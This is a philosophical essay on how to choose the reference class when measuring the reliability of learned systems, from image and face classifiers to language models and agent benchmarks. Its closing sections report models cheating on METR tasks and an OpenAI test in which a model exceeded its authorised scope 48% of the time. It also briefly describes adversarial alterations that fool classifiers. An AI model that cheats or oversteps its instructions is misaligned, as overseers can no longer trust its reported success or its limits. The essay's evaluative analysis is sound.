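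Dutant and Olsson also doubt that p(x) is what matters for justification, even where it can be measured. They imagine that Smith, the tree-watcher, is now careless and takes any tree with fairly big leaves for a maple. Her method does badly in general but well near maples. At least on a natural reading of Salmon's restriction, someone could check whether she is near maples without knowing whether her belief is true. If the rule uses that feature, her belief counts as reliably formed, although she has only been lucky in her surroundings. A poor classifier could likewise count as reliable if its catalogue contained almost nothing but hammers.

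This is a serious objection to using p(x) as a measure of justification, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how likely the label is to be right. The share of hammers in the catalogue affects that probability, as it affected precision earlier, even though it doesn't reflect the program's skill.

### Limiting the splits

The remaining option is to limit which features may split a type. One could allow only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. Dutant and Olsson object that psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same event differently, and that it isn't clear why any one of them should have priority.

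Limits can also leave more than one broadest class. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose that developers may split photographs only by whether they are well lit and whether they are close-ups, and that the classifier fails only on dark, distant shots. A well-lit close-up then belongs to two broadest homogeneous classes, the well-lit photographs and the close-ups. This is harmless because both have a success rate of 100%. But the rates differ in a series of urn draws that Salmon describes. A quarter of the prime-numbered draws are red, as are three-quarters of the even-numbered ones, and each of these series is otherwise random. Only the second draw belongs to both, since 2 is the only even prime, so the overlap contains no other draws to count.

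Kampa (2017), in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, tries to repair Beebe's rule with a better-motivated limit. A narrower type counts only if it involves a narrower problem, a more specific procedure or a more specific kind of system. Suppose a type has five instances that don't differ in any of these respects, and three produced true beliefs while two produced false ones. The three that produced true beliefs don't count as a separate type, so the reliability stays at 60%.

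This seems to exclude too much. Someone who sees a duck in sunshine is better justified than someone who sees one in fog, but both may well use the same procedure and kind of visual system. Kampa replies that an information-processing problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Sunshine and fog provide different inputs, so seeing in favourable conditions is a narrower problem than seeing in general.

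For a classifier, that reply lets process types collapse into single cases again, because any set of files defines a narrower mapping, even a set of one. Kampa argues that his types don't reduce to single cases because different individuals could share them. But a thousand computers could run the same program on the same file and all produce the same label, right or wrong. Tolly (2019) reaches a similar verdict on the whole proposal in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, arguing that it makes process types far too narrow on one reading and leaves the implications of reliabilism unclear on the other.

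Kampa suggests a way to make inputs coarser. If Jones can't distinguish mauve from purple, the two shades can count as the same input for him. We could do something similar for a neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, because it processes a photograph in stages and very different files can produce similar internal values at the later ones. Grouping files by those values could give success rates between 0% and 100%. But Kampa's condition doesn't determine which stage to use or how similar the values must be, and the success rate depends on both. If we group by the final label, the hammer photograph is in a class with a 97% success rate, but if we group by the original pixels, the rate is 100% or 0%.

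Salmon had a more modest standard for practical use. He called a class epistemically homogeneous if people know or suspect that some feature would split it, but don't know which. Developers can often find such a class, and using its success rate is sensible, but the rate then depends partly on what they know. If a colleague discovers that wet ground causes errors, the right class for the hammer photograph changes, although the program and the photograph are the same. Beebe wanted objective homogeneity, which doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge.

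### Typing by what happens in the believer's mind

Other reliabilists look for the type in the believer's own thinking. Juan Comesaña defines it by the belief and the evidence on which the believer bases it. The person who can't see the photograph has only the label to go on, so her type is something like "believing that a photograph shows a hammer because the classifier labelled it 'hammer'". That covers night and day photographs alike, and in the developers' test its success rate was 97%. (The belief has to be a general kind of belief that people can hold about many photographs. A belief about one particular photograph is simply true or false, which would bring back the Single Case Problem.)

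Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's account fails and gives reliabilism new implausible verdicts. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* (2016) proposes a finer-grained account of basing a belief on something. That account might distinguish two people who rely on different things, but it can't distinguish a night photograph from a day photograph for someone who relies only on the label. Comesaña and Bishop (2010) both argued that rival theories of justification face the generality problem too.

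Lyons defines the process type by the complete algorithm that the believer's mind carries out, together with its parameters, which are psychological variables that systematically affect the processing. A parameter might be how closely the believer is paying attention, but it can't be the lighting in a photograph she never sees, which Goldman's view also excludes from the process.

Olsson, in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016), and Martin Jönsson instead rely on how people describe the way others form beliefs. They argue that these descriptions tend to converge, and that the shared description supplies the type. Jönsson tested this and found that people chose general words such as "seeing" and "hearing" and said little about specific conditions. People asked about the hammer belief would probably say that she believes it because the computer says so.

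So all three approaches give a broad type, but they differ in how broad it is. Comesaña's type concerns one label, while the everyday description may cover everything the program produces. Lyons's type could be broader still. Suppose a good classifier and a bad one display their labels on identical screens. If the process includes only what happens in the believer's head, trusting the good classifier is the same process as trusting the bad one. To separate them, Lyons would have to count the program's computations, which happen outside the believer, as part of the process.

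Suppose a second user sees both the label "hammer" and the time the photograph was taken. If she bases her belief on both, then on Comesaña's account her belief falls under a narrower type, whose success rate in the developers' test was three out of four. On Lyons's account, the type changes only if the time affects how she processes the label, perhaps by making her hesitate. If she reads the time and ignores it, then on both accounts she is in the same position as someone who never saw it.

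Conee and Feldman describe a similar difference among people who identify trees. An expert and a novice may have the same view of a tree, but the expert follows a different routine and is better justified. Similarly, a knowledgeable user of the classifier might accept its labels only for daytime photographs. Her process would be slightly more reliable than that of a user who accepted every label, though both use the same program. In the developers' test, 8,995 of the 9,500 labels she accepted would have been correct, or 94.7%, compared with 94% of all labels.

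The user who ignores the time keeps the type with the 97% success rate, while the user who takes it into account gets a type whose rate may be much lower. This seems to reward ignoring a warning. Goldman's original theory can avoid this because it denies justification to a believer who had another reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. Checking the time and remembering that the program does badly at night could be such a process.

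Two people can therefore read the same label and form beliefs by processes that differ in reliability. This means that these accounts don't assign a single probability of correctness to the label itself, which is not a problem for a theory of justification, because such a theory is about believers. The accounts also don't specify which photographs to count for a user who knows only the label. That user's broad process type includes any grid of pixels that the program would label "hammer", even one that looks like static. A reliabilist who accepts that type must limit the evaluation in some other way, for example to photographs similar to the one that was labeled.

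## Measuring reliability over similar inputs

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues for a limit of this kind. His main example resembles the hammer case. He starts by claiming that almost any learned system is unreliable when measured over all the inputs it could receive. Most possible inputs to an image classifier look like static, and few programs can decline to label them. Classifiers also make errors on realistic pictures. They have labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" and a mushroom on some wood "nail", and they often fail on vehicles in unusual poses.

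People seem to get justified beliefs from learned systems. A program that estimates house prices can be more accurate than people on the kinds of houses it was fitted to, even if it is less accurate than they are on other kinds. If beliefs about the familiar kinds are justified, the program's failures on other kinds can't all count against them. A narrower process type would exclude those failures, but Buijsman argues that reliabilists have no acceptable way to get one. Accounts based on the user's own thinking give broad types, and Beebe's rule gives types whose outputs are all right or all wrong. He concludes that reliabilists should keep the type broad and measure reliability over only part of it.

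Goldman's theory doesn't require believers to know anything about the reliability of their processes, so it would be awkward for a reliabilist to reply, as a sceptic could, that someone who knows so little about a program isn't justified in believing it.

The larger gap is that the argument shows only that the range must be smaller than all possible inputs. Alston's restriction to typical situations would also exclude static. Buijsman wants a narrower range because a system can be much more reliable on some ordinary cases than on others. Measuring reliability over all of them would give every output the same grade.

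### Similar contents and similar inputs

Buijsman proposes choosing the range partly by the content of the belief. He cites tests in which image classifiers did well on hammers, teapots and cats but badly on screens and printers, so a program's record on printers is little help in deciding whether to believe it about a hammer. For the hammer belief, the range should contain the cases where the program outputs "hammer" and those where "hammer" would have been the right answer, so that hammers the program missed count against it.

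Buijsman doesn't write this as a formula, but it is easy to do so. Let a be the number of correct "hammer" labels, b the number of wrong ones, and c the number of hammers that the program labelled as something else. The success rate over his range is then

a / (a + b + c).

In the invented test of 1,000 photographs, a = 18, b = 7 and c = 2, so the rate is 18/27, or 67%. Precision, a/(a + b), is 18/25, or 72%.

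The gap between these figures matters to anyone who wants the probability that the label is right. The user already knows that the output is "hammer", so the photograph can't be one of the missed hammers. Buijsman could reply that he is measuring justification, and that a program that misses many hammers is bad at telling hammers from other things. That reply is reasonable, but it means his figure is not the probability that the label is right.

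The rest of the proposal concerns the input. Only inputs close enough to the actual one count, so a reliabilist needs a distance function, which is a rule for measuring how far apart two inputs are. As a concrete example, Buijsman gives one that Sandra Wachter and two colleagues used in work on explaining automated decisions:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Here xₖ is the value of the k-th variable for input x, such as an applicant's age. MADₖ is the variable's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each person's value and the variable's median. It measures how much the variable usually varies, and dividing by it keeps variables measured on larger scales from dominating the others. The formula is a weighted Manhattan distance because it adds up the differences across variables, as someone walking in Manhattan adds the blocks east to the blocks north.

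Suppose a lender uses a learned system to predict whether people will repay loans. Its records cover five people, aged 28, 34, 40, 46 and 61, who earn £22,000, £26,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £60,000 respectively. (A real lender would have many more people and variables.) The median age is 40. The differences from it are 12, 6, 0, 6 and 21 years, and their median is 6. The median income is £30,000, and the same steps give a median absolute deviation of £8,000. Ana is the 40-year-old and Ben is the 46-year-old, so the distance between them is

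|40 − 46|/6 + |30,000 − 38,000|/8,000 = 1 + 1 = 2.

Without the division, the distance would be 6 + 8,000, and the age difference would hardly matter.

Buijsman adds that the changes to the input should be plausible. When judging a label for a face, for example, one should consider faces with different noses but not faces with a third eye. He also requires the reliability to be non-accidental, which roughly means that evolution, learning or training adjusted the process to similar inputs. He leaves a full account of this to later work.

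### Faces from six parliaments

Buijsman applies his view to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018), which tested three commercial services that labelled faces "female" or "male". It tested the versions available in April and May 2017, using official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers sorted into a lighter group and a darker group of three types each. The researchers judged gender from names, titles and appearance.

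| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 93.7% right | 90.0% right | 87.9% right |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Darker women | 21.3% | 79.2% | 65.5% | 65.3% |

If the photograph shows a white man, Buijsman's range consists mainly of other white men's faces, on which all three services were almost perfect. If it shows a darker-skinned woman, the range consists of faces on which the services were wrong between a fifth and a third of the time. Two users who can't see the photographs could therefore have the same information about the same service, and only one would have a justified belief, which a reliabilist can accept.

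The groups only approximate what Buijsman has in mind, because the study sorted faces by skin type and gender and didn't measure distances between them. Other similarities might matter too, such as pose and resolution, which varied more in the African photographs than in the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and included many people of both skin groups. The pattern remained, and Microsoft's classifier made errors there only on darker women, labelling 23.8% of them "male". The researchers also thought skin colour might be standing in for face shape or for how people display gender. A distance function would have to give each of these features some weight.

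It is also unclear whether the high accuracy on white men was non-accidental in Buijsman's sense. He suggests the training data consisted mostly of white men's faces. This may be true, but the companies' documentation didn't describe the training data, and if it were true, we wouldn't expect Face++ to do as well on darker men as on lighter men.

The study also reveals a problem with the content condition. Face++ labelled about 93 of the 271 darker women "male", but only about 2 of the 318 darker men "female". Its "female" labels for darker faces were therefore right about 99% of the time, and its "male" labels about 77% of the time. (The paper calls these figures "true positive rates", which usually means something else, but only this reading fits the group sizes.) Buijsman's range for "female" also includes the 93 women labelled "male", so the success rate for "female" is 178/(178 + 2 +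 93), or 65%. For "male" it is 316/(316 + 93 + 2), or 77%. His measure therefore ranks the "male" label above the "female" label for darker faces, although a user who reads "male" is far more likely to be misled.

### Barns, façades and sums

Other reliabilists have argued for a wider range. Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, hold that justification requires a process to be reliable across a wide range of possible environments. They support this with variations on a case of Goldman's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly tells his son that a building is a barn, but the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road.

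In Henderson and Horgan's version, every yellow building in the area is a real barn, and many of the others are façades. Athena has long experience of barns and judges by their general look. Her beliefs seem justified, although she is often wrong here. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and now she takes every yellow building for a barn. This makes her always right here, but her beliefs seem unjustified. Judging justification by local reliability appears to give the wrong result for both women, while judging it by reliability across many environments gives the right one.

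Buijsman thinks that requirement is too strict. A cardboard cut-out could fool young birds, which recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak, but this shouldn't make their perception in the nest unreliable. He replies that Fortuna is right only by luck, so she fails the non-accidental condition. She probably fails the similarity condition too, since she would miss a barn repainted red, which is a small change. Athena is a harder case for him. He says that "similar" doesn't mean "nearby", so if the area with façades is small, real barns elsewhere fill most of her range and her belief is justified. If the area is large and varied enough to fill her range, she isn't justified, although nobody should blame her.

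These replies need a probability distribution over inputs to give a success rate. A distance function only determines which inputs count. From the road, a good façade and a barn produce the same visual input, so the distance between them is zero and both belong in Athena's range, however small it is. Her reliability then depends on how much weight each gets. Suppose the area has 10 barns and 90 façades, and the whole country has 10,000 barns and no other façades. A building that looks like this is a barn 10% of the time in the area, but about 99% of the time (10,000/10,090) in the country as a whole. Buijsman speaks of "plausible" or "probable" changes to the input, but calling a change probable already presupposes a distribution.

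Lyons's case of the person who multiplies by adding also challenges local measurement, because a small enough range around 2 × 2 would make the answer "4" count as reliable. Buijsman replies that nobody may choose a range by looking at where the process succeeds, and that a range must have some minimum size. If the range contains every problem with numbers from 1 to 3, the person gets only 2 × 2 right, which is one of nine. The content condition would also give a low figure, one in five, because the person gets only 2 × 2 right among the problems where they answer "4" or should: 1 × 3, 3 × 1, 2 × 2, 1 × 4 and 4 × 1.

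This reply works because the person fails on everything near 2 × 2. It is less clear what to say about a process that succeeds on all nearby inputs for a bad reason. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues mention relied on surgeons' ink marks. Many of the photographs most similar to one of a marked lesion may also show marked lesions, and the classifier's training explains why it does well on them. Yet relying on ink seems no better than Fortuna's relying on yellow. Buijsman could say that removing the ink is a small and plausible change, so the range should also include unmarked lesions, but whether the change is small depends on the distance function.

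### Choosing the distance and the radius

The loan example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the lender has checked many predictions about past applicants who resemble Ana, and all of these predictions satisfy the content condition. There are 400 predictions within a distance of 1, and 360 of them were right. There are 1,600 within a distance of 2, and 1,200 of them were right. The prediction about Ana is therefore 90% reliable with the smaller radius and 75% reliable with the larger one. If justification requires 80% reliability, the belief about Ana is justified only with the smaller radius. Neither radius is unreasonable, since the smaller one includes people who earn what Ana earns and are up to six years older or younger, and the larger one includes Ben.

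Buijsman says only that ranges should be "reasonably large, but not too large". He might add, as Alston did about typical situations, that justification is vague too. Such a vague range is enough when every reasonable radius gives roughly the same answer, as it probably would for white men's faces in the 2017 tests. It doesn't help with Ana, and it helps even less if someone wants a number rather than just a verdict.

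Still, the proposal makes part of the problem easier. Once the distance function is fixed, a smaller range around Ana always lies inside a larger one. This is the nested case that Venn considered mild, and Reichenbach's rule applies to it. But the range that the rule selects would shrink as the lender gathered more records. For the hammer classifier, the rate would end at 100% or 0%. For loans, whose outcomes the records don't determine, it would approach p(x), the chance of success for that exact input. Buijsman's minimum size stops the range from shrinking that far, but he doesn't say what the minimum is.

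The choice of distance function brings back the harder problem of overlapping classes. Chloe is 50 and earns £30,000, so her Manhattan distance from Ana is 10/6, or about 1.7, which makes her closer to Ana than Ben is. Another common measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Chloe's straight-line distance from Ana is still about 1.7, but Ben's is only √2, or about 1.4. A range based on Manhattan distance can therefore include Chloe and exclude Ben, while a range based on straight-line distance can include Ben and exclude Chloe.

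Even the formula that Buijsman cites requires a reference class, because the median absolute deviation has to be calculated over some population. If the lender used a wealthier set of applicants whose incomes had a median absolute deviation of £16,000, and the figure for age stayed at 6, the distance between Ana and Ben would fall from 2 to 1.5.

Deciding which contents are similar raises the same issue. Suppose that, among photographs close to the hammer photograph, 100 cases involve the label "hammer" and the program gets 90 right. Another 300 involve other hand tools, and it gets 180 right. Its reliability is 90% if only "hammer" counts as similar content, but 270/400, or 67.5%, if the other tools count too. Buijsman sensibly forbids choosing between these groupings by their success rates, but he provides no other rule.

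### Scoring an output by its neighbours

Machine-learning researchers face the same choices when they build programs that check an output against similar examples. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) describes one such program, called an epistemic classifier. It compares the label that a neural network gives an input with the labels of the training examples within a chosen distance. If all these neighbours have the network's label, the program outputs "I know". If only some do, it outputs "I may know". If none do, or there are no neighbours, it outputs "I don't know".

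The program can look for neighbours among the original inputs, among the values that the network computes at later stages, or at several stages combined. Virani and colleagues found the distance function the most troublesome part. In the original inputs and at early stages, examples that are mathematically close often differ in meaning. Later stages bring examples of the same class together, but an input that an attacker has changed to fool the network may be close to examples of the wrong class at those stages. Virani and colleagues therefore recommend using at least two stages.

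The radius alone can change the report. If it is very small, no input has neighbours and every report is "I don't know", while if it is very large, every input has neighbours of every class and every report is "I may know". The researchers chose the radius that produced the most "I know" reports on a separate dataset. This makes the program useful more often, but it gives no reason to think that this radius is the one that matters for justification.

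The researchers compared this method with the simpler one of trusting an output whenever the network's top score is high enough. On ordinary images of handwritten digits, the two performed about equally well. The neighbour method returned "I know" for 59.0% of the images, and the network was right on 99.7% of those. The simpler method accepted 62.2%, and the network was right on 99.8% of those. The neighbour method did much better when the researchers altered the images to cause errors. The simpler method accepted 85.1% of the altered images, although the network was right on only 2.6% of those. The neighbour method returned "I know" for almost none of the altered images.

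The neighbour method's advantage was smaller on altered images of traffic signs, where it still labelled 14.0% of the images "I know", nearly all of them wrongly, compared with 63.1% for the simpler method. The networks and datasets in these tests were small, and the researchers warned that searching for neighbours takes a lot of computation with larger ones.

An "I know" report records that the neighbours' labels agree, whereas Buijsman's measure is a success rate. To find out how far to trust these reports, someone has to count how often they are right, and the result depends on the mix of inputs. On data about the stability of electricity grids, "I know" outputs were right 99.2% of the time on ordinary test cases. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, the figure fell to 85.8% with one kind of noise and 73.8% with another, although the network, the training examples and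 the radius had not changed.

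## Letting intended use fix the reference class

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a product performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. A battery sold for use between 0°C and 40°C isn't unreliable just because it would fail in a furnace. If the same holds for learned systems, we may not need to measure distances between inputs, because a system's intended use determines which cases count. If an online shop uses a classifier to sort product pictures, the classifier's reliability is its success rate on product pictures, and mistakes on static or on snapshots of building sites don't affect it.

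To yield a number, a description of the use has to settle how often each kind of case turns up, as well as which kinds do. If a use U involves several kinds of case k, then

P(correct | U) = Σₖ P(k | U) × P(correct | k, U).

The intended use "sorting product pictures" covers both hammers on a white background and black gloves on a black one, so the classifier's reliability depends on how much of each the shop sells.

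### Functions that come from history

Peter Graham bases a version of reliabilism on function in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012) and later work. He thinks a thing's function usually depends on its history. Hearts regularly pump blood and make a noise, but as Graham explains in *Warrant, functions, history*, we have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a noise, so pumping is their function. More exactly, an effect is a trait's function if it benefits the organism and the trait persists because of that benefit.

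The history also determines which conditions are normal: those in which the trait had the effects that gave it its function, and relevantly similar ones. A belief has warrant, Graham's preferred word for justification, if the process that produced it has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is working as it did when it acquired that function. The process must be reliable in normal conditions, but the believer doesn't have to be in them. A heart that beats properly in a surgeon's dish is working normally even though it pumps no blood. Similarly, someone whose eyes and brain work normally can have warranted beliefs while a machine feeds them illusions.

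This range differs from Alston's, which consists of the situations we typically encounter. If convincing holograms became common next year, they would enter Alston's range, but they would not immediately become normal conditions for human sight.

Graham allows that functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as from evolution, since learned behaviour also persists because it worked. Fitting a classifier looks similar, because the procedure keeps parameter changes that reduce error. Buijsman therefore accepts that Graham's account probably covers beliefs taken from learned systems.

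The requirement of a benefit makes this less certain. Graham includes it partly because of clay crystals that build dams in streams. The crystals persist because the dams keep them in place, but building dams isn't their function, since nothing is good or bad for a crystal. It is hard to see what would be good for an image classifier either. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (Graham 2023) discusses a theory of Justin Garson's that might help. On Garson's theory, an activity is a trait's function if it led to the trait being kept or reproduced in preference to others. Graham now prefers to assign functions to the parts of systems that maintain themselves. A classifier doesn't maintain itself, but he thinks a society might. Perhaps a hospital could too, and then a classifier that helped keep it running could have a function as one of its parts.

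Even if training gives a classifier a function, having that function doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Graham notes that sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although perhaps one in a billion succeeds. This is why he requires that a belief-forming process was selected for producing true beliefs reliably. Training keeps the option with the lowest error among those it tries, and that option may still be right only 60% of the time. So developers might learn from the training history which cases to test, but they would still have to test the classifier on those cases to find its success rate.

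### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors have long prescribed some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The philosopher Alex London suggested judging opaque learned systems the same way, and *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2025) works out what this would involve.

They start from London and Jonathan Kimmelman's argument that a drug alone isn't a treatment. It helps only at certain doses, on a certain schedule, in certain patients and alongside certain other treatments. Kimmelman and London call this package an intervention ensemble. Clinical researchers test different versions of it to find the values that work best and the boundaries beyond which the drug stops being useful.

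Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package for learned systems, drawing on guidelines for reporting medical AI studies. Developers would record who should use the system, on what equipment and with what data. They would also state how they measured its performance, why they chose that measure, and what the system's outputs are for. An electric screwdriver turns screws, but someone may use it to hang a painting. Similarly, a program may classify scans to inform a doctor's decision or to replace it, and replacing it may require a much lower error rate.

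One account distinguishes two kinds of reliability. A system has ensemble-reliability if it works under the conditions in which its developers built and tested it. It has use-reliability if people can also depend on it under new conditions. They can judge whether it has use-reliability by comparing the new conditions with the recorded original ones.

This approach suits a device with one job and a known group of patients. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women attending breast screening to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with a learned system. The two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and using the system greatly reduced the readers' workload. The trial fixed the population, the process and the outcome in advance. Because the process included a human reader, the result is evidence about the reader and the system together,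 not about the system's labels alone.

Stating a system's intended use can settle which reliability figure to start from. Suppose a program flags 90% of scans that show cancer and 5% of those that don't. As with the "hammer" labels, its precision depends on prevalence. A flag is right about 10% of the time in a screening programme where 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 67% of the time in a clinic for women with symptoms, where 1,000 of 10,000 have it. A doctor can choose between these figures by knowing which service she works in, without measuring the distance between any two scans.

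The average for the screening programme may not be the right final figure for the doctor's patient. She may be unusually young, or have had surgery that alters the scan, and the average includes few such women. Ratti and Zuchowski leave it to the physician to judge whether a patient is similar enough to the people in a drug's trials. That is sensible medical practice, but it means that a statement of use fixes only the broadest class. Within that class, the doctor faces the same problem of overlapping classes as the developers who had to judge a hammer photographed at night.

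### Whose idea of normal?

Buijsman thinks Graham comes close to the right range, but he doubts that anyone can say which circumstances are normal for a learned system. Training data can leave out cases that everyone would call normal, so resemblance to that data may not be the right test. Buijsman cites a test in which a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but mislabelled 97% of their possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus "snowplow" and a scooter doing a wheelie "parachute". Other researchers got programs to misread stop signs by sticking a few pieces of tape on the signs. Buijsman argues that the data are at fault here, not the people who use the program on such cases.

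Graham could reply by distinguishing grades of warrant. His lowest grade requires a process that is reliable in normal conditions and is working normally. The next grade also requires conditions to be normal now. What counts as normal depends on the program's history, so an overturned bus can be abnormal for the program no matter how often buses overturn. A belief based on the label "snowplow" could then have the lower grade of warrant but not the higher one.

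This reply works for asking whether the program is doing what training shaped it to do. It helps less for asking how likely the label is to be right, because the lower grade doesn't depend on that likelihood. The higher grade is more relevant, but awarding it means deciding whether the photograph is "relevantly similar" to the training data. Buijsman's distance function was meant for deciding this, but using it requires choosing features and a radius.

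The normal circumstances might instead be the ones the designers had in mind. Graham points out that a consciously designed item's purpose, plan and intended circumstances are separate, so the item may not work where its designers meant it to. Buijsman adds that designers can intend too wide or too narrow a range of uses. If they hope that a program will work everywhere, its failures in remote uses would count against beliefs about the cases it handles well. Conversely, GPT-3, an early large language model, could do many tasks that its developers probably hadn't planned for. Buijsman thinks it would be absurd if users were unjustified in relying on it for those tasks just because nobody had intended them.

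One could answer the first worry by using tested conditions instead of intentions to fix the reference class. A manufacturer's hope that a drug cures everything doesn't add to the diseases that trials have shown it treats. The GPT-3 case is harder to answer this way, because GPT-3 could be accurate on a task before anyone had tested it, just as a drug can work for a disease that no trial covered. Testing provides evidence of reliability, but process reliabilism doesn't require the believer to have that evidence.

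Graham's theory suggests another answer. If people keep using a model for translation because its translations are good, that feedback might give it a new function, with its own normal circumstances. But Graham says a beneficial new trait acquires a function only when its benefit starts to explain why the trait persists. So the first person to rely on GPT-3 for translation would lack warrant, while a later user translating the same sentence with the same model could have it.

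We could also look for the function in the person who reads the output. In his work on testimony, Graham assigns the relevant function to our capacity to understand what others tell us and filter out what seems wrong. People presumably acquired this capacity by dealing with other people, and a fluent program could easily pass the filter whether or not its answers were true. The reader's belief might then be warranted, but we would learn very little from this about how likely the answer is to be correct.

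### A model that answers anything

General-purpose language models make the choice of range much harder because they come with no list of uses. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that they lack reflective grounds for their outputs but reliably transmit information people have already established. On this view, they can provide the kind of justification that reliabilists describe. But a model could be right about nearly all capital cities and wrong about most page references in obscure books. Whether it is reliable depends on which questions count, and describing its use as "answering questions" doesn't settle that, because the description covers both kinds.

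The training history doesn't single out one function either. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge number of documents. Predicting a document well sometimes means reproducing its mistakes. Later training usually rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. So the model's functions could include predicting text, pleasing readers and passing checks, and only some of these would favour true answers.

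A narrower description of the intended use, such as "answering questions about medicines", still covers different cases. A researcher writing in Harvard Medicine reports that replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name in a prompt can change a model's answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with generic names and 75% of the time with brand names. If pharmacists use generic names in 90% of their questions and patients use them in 20%, the model is right 93% of the time for pharmacists and 79% for patients. Two groups can therefore use the same model for the same purpose and get different success rates. Someone who has just typed a brand name should start with a 75% estimate that the answer is right, whichever group she belongs to.

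Repetition matters too, especially for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running code or operating a website. Suppose a company wants an agent to process expense claims, and two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. The first has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any claim, while the second always succeeds on four-fifths of claims and always fails on the rest. If each agent runs a randomly chosen claim five times, the chance that every run succeeds is 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the first and 80% for the second, even though they have the same job description and average success rate.

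### One model with several scores

A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and its task. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent must explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, connected Astra to the games through two harnesses.

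According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Harness | Reasoning effort | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |
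| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |

The 96.7% figure comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Extra computing doesn't explain the higher scores, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. The process changed, while the model and the benchmark stayed the same. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

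A reader's purpose helps determine which score to use. Someone who wants to compare models from different companies should use the harness that treats them alike. TNW reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Someone who wants to predict how Astra will do on similar games with OpenAI's own settings should use the 99.9%. But a reader could not choose the harness by knowing what Astra is for, and neither score shows how often Astra gets a tax question right.

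In other cases, the number depends on what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR therefore fixes the success rate and finds the matching task length, rather than choosing a class of tasks and finding the success rate. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

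Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of one length, with four honest successes, four cases of cheating and two plain failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating. This length of task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Discarding attempts also changes the set of cases, and the remaining attempts may be on easier tasks if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. An employer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, so stating the purpose also helps testers choose a scoring rule.

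A faulty test can also make measured success differ from intended success. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 reported software problems and accepts a fix if the changed software passes certain tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed all 500 problems correctly could therefore score 84% or less if the tests rejected its fixes for all 82. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests were likely to be more common among the problems OpenAI selected. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so success on those problems is a poor guide to success on new ones. A separate OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark.

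An agent can also complete a task by doing something that nobody authorised. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their intended scope. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so in 0% of cases. A user may therefore need to know how often an agent stays within its instructions as well as how often it finishes the work. A 0% rate in a test does not rule out later failures. If a model had no failures in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

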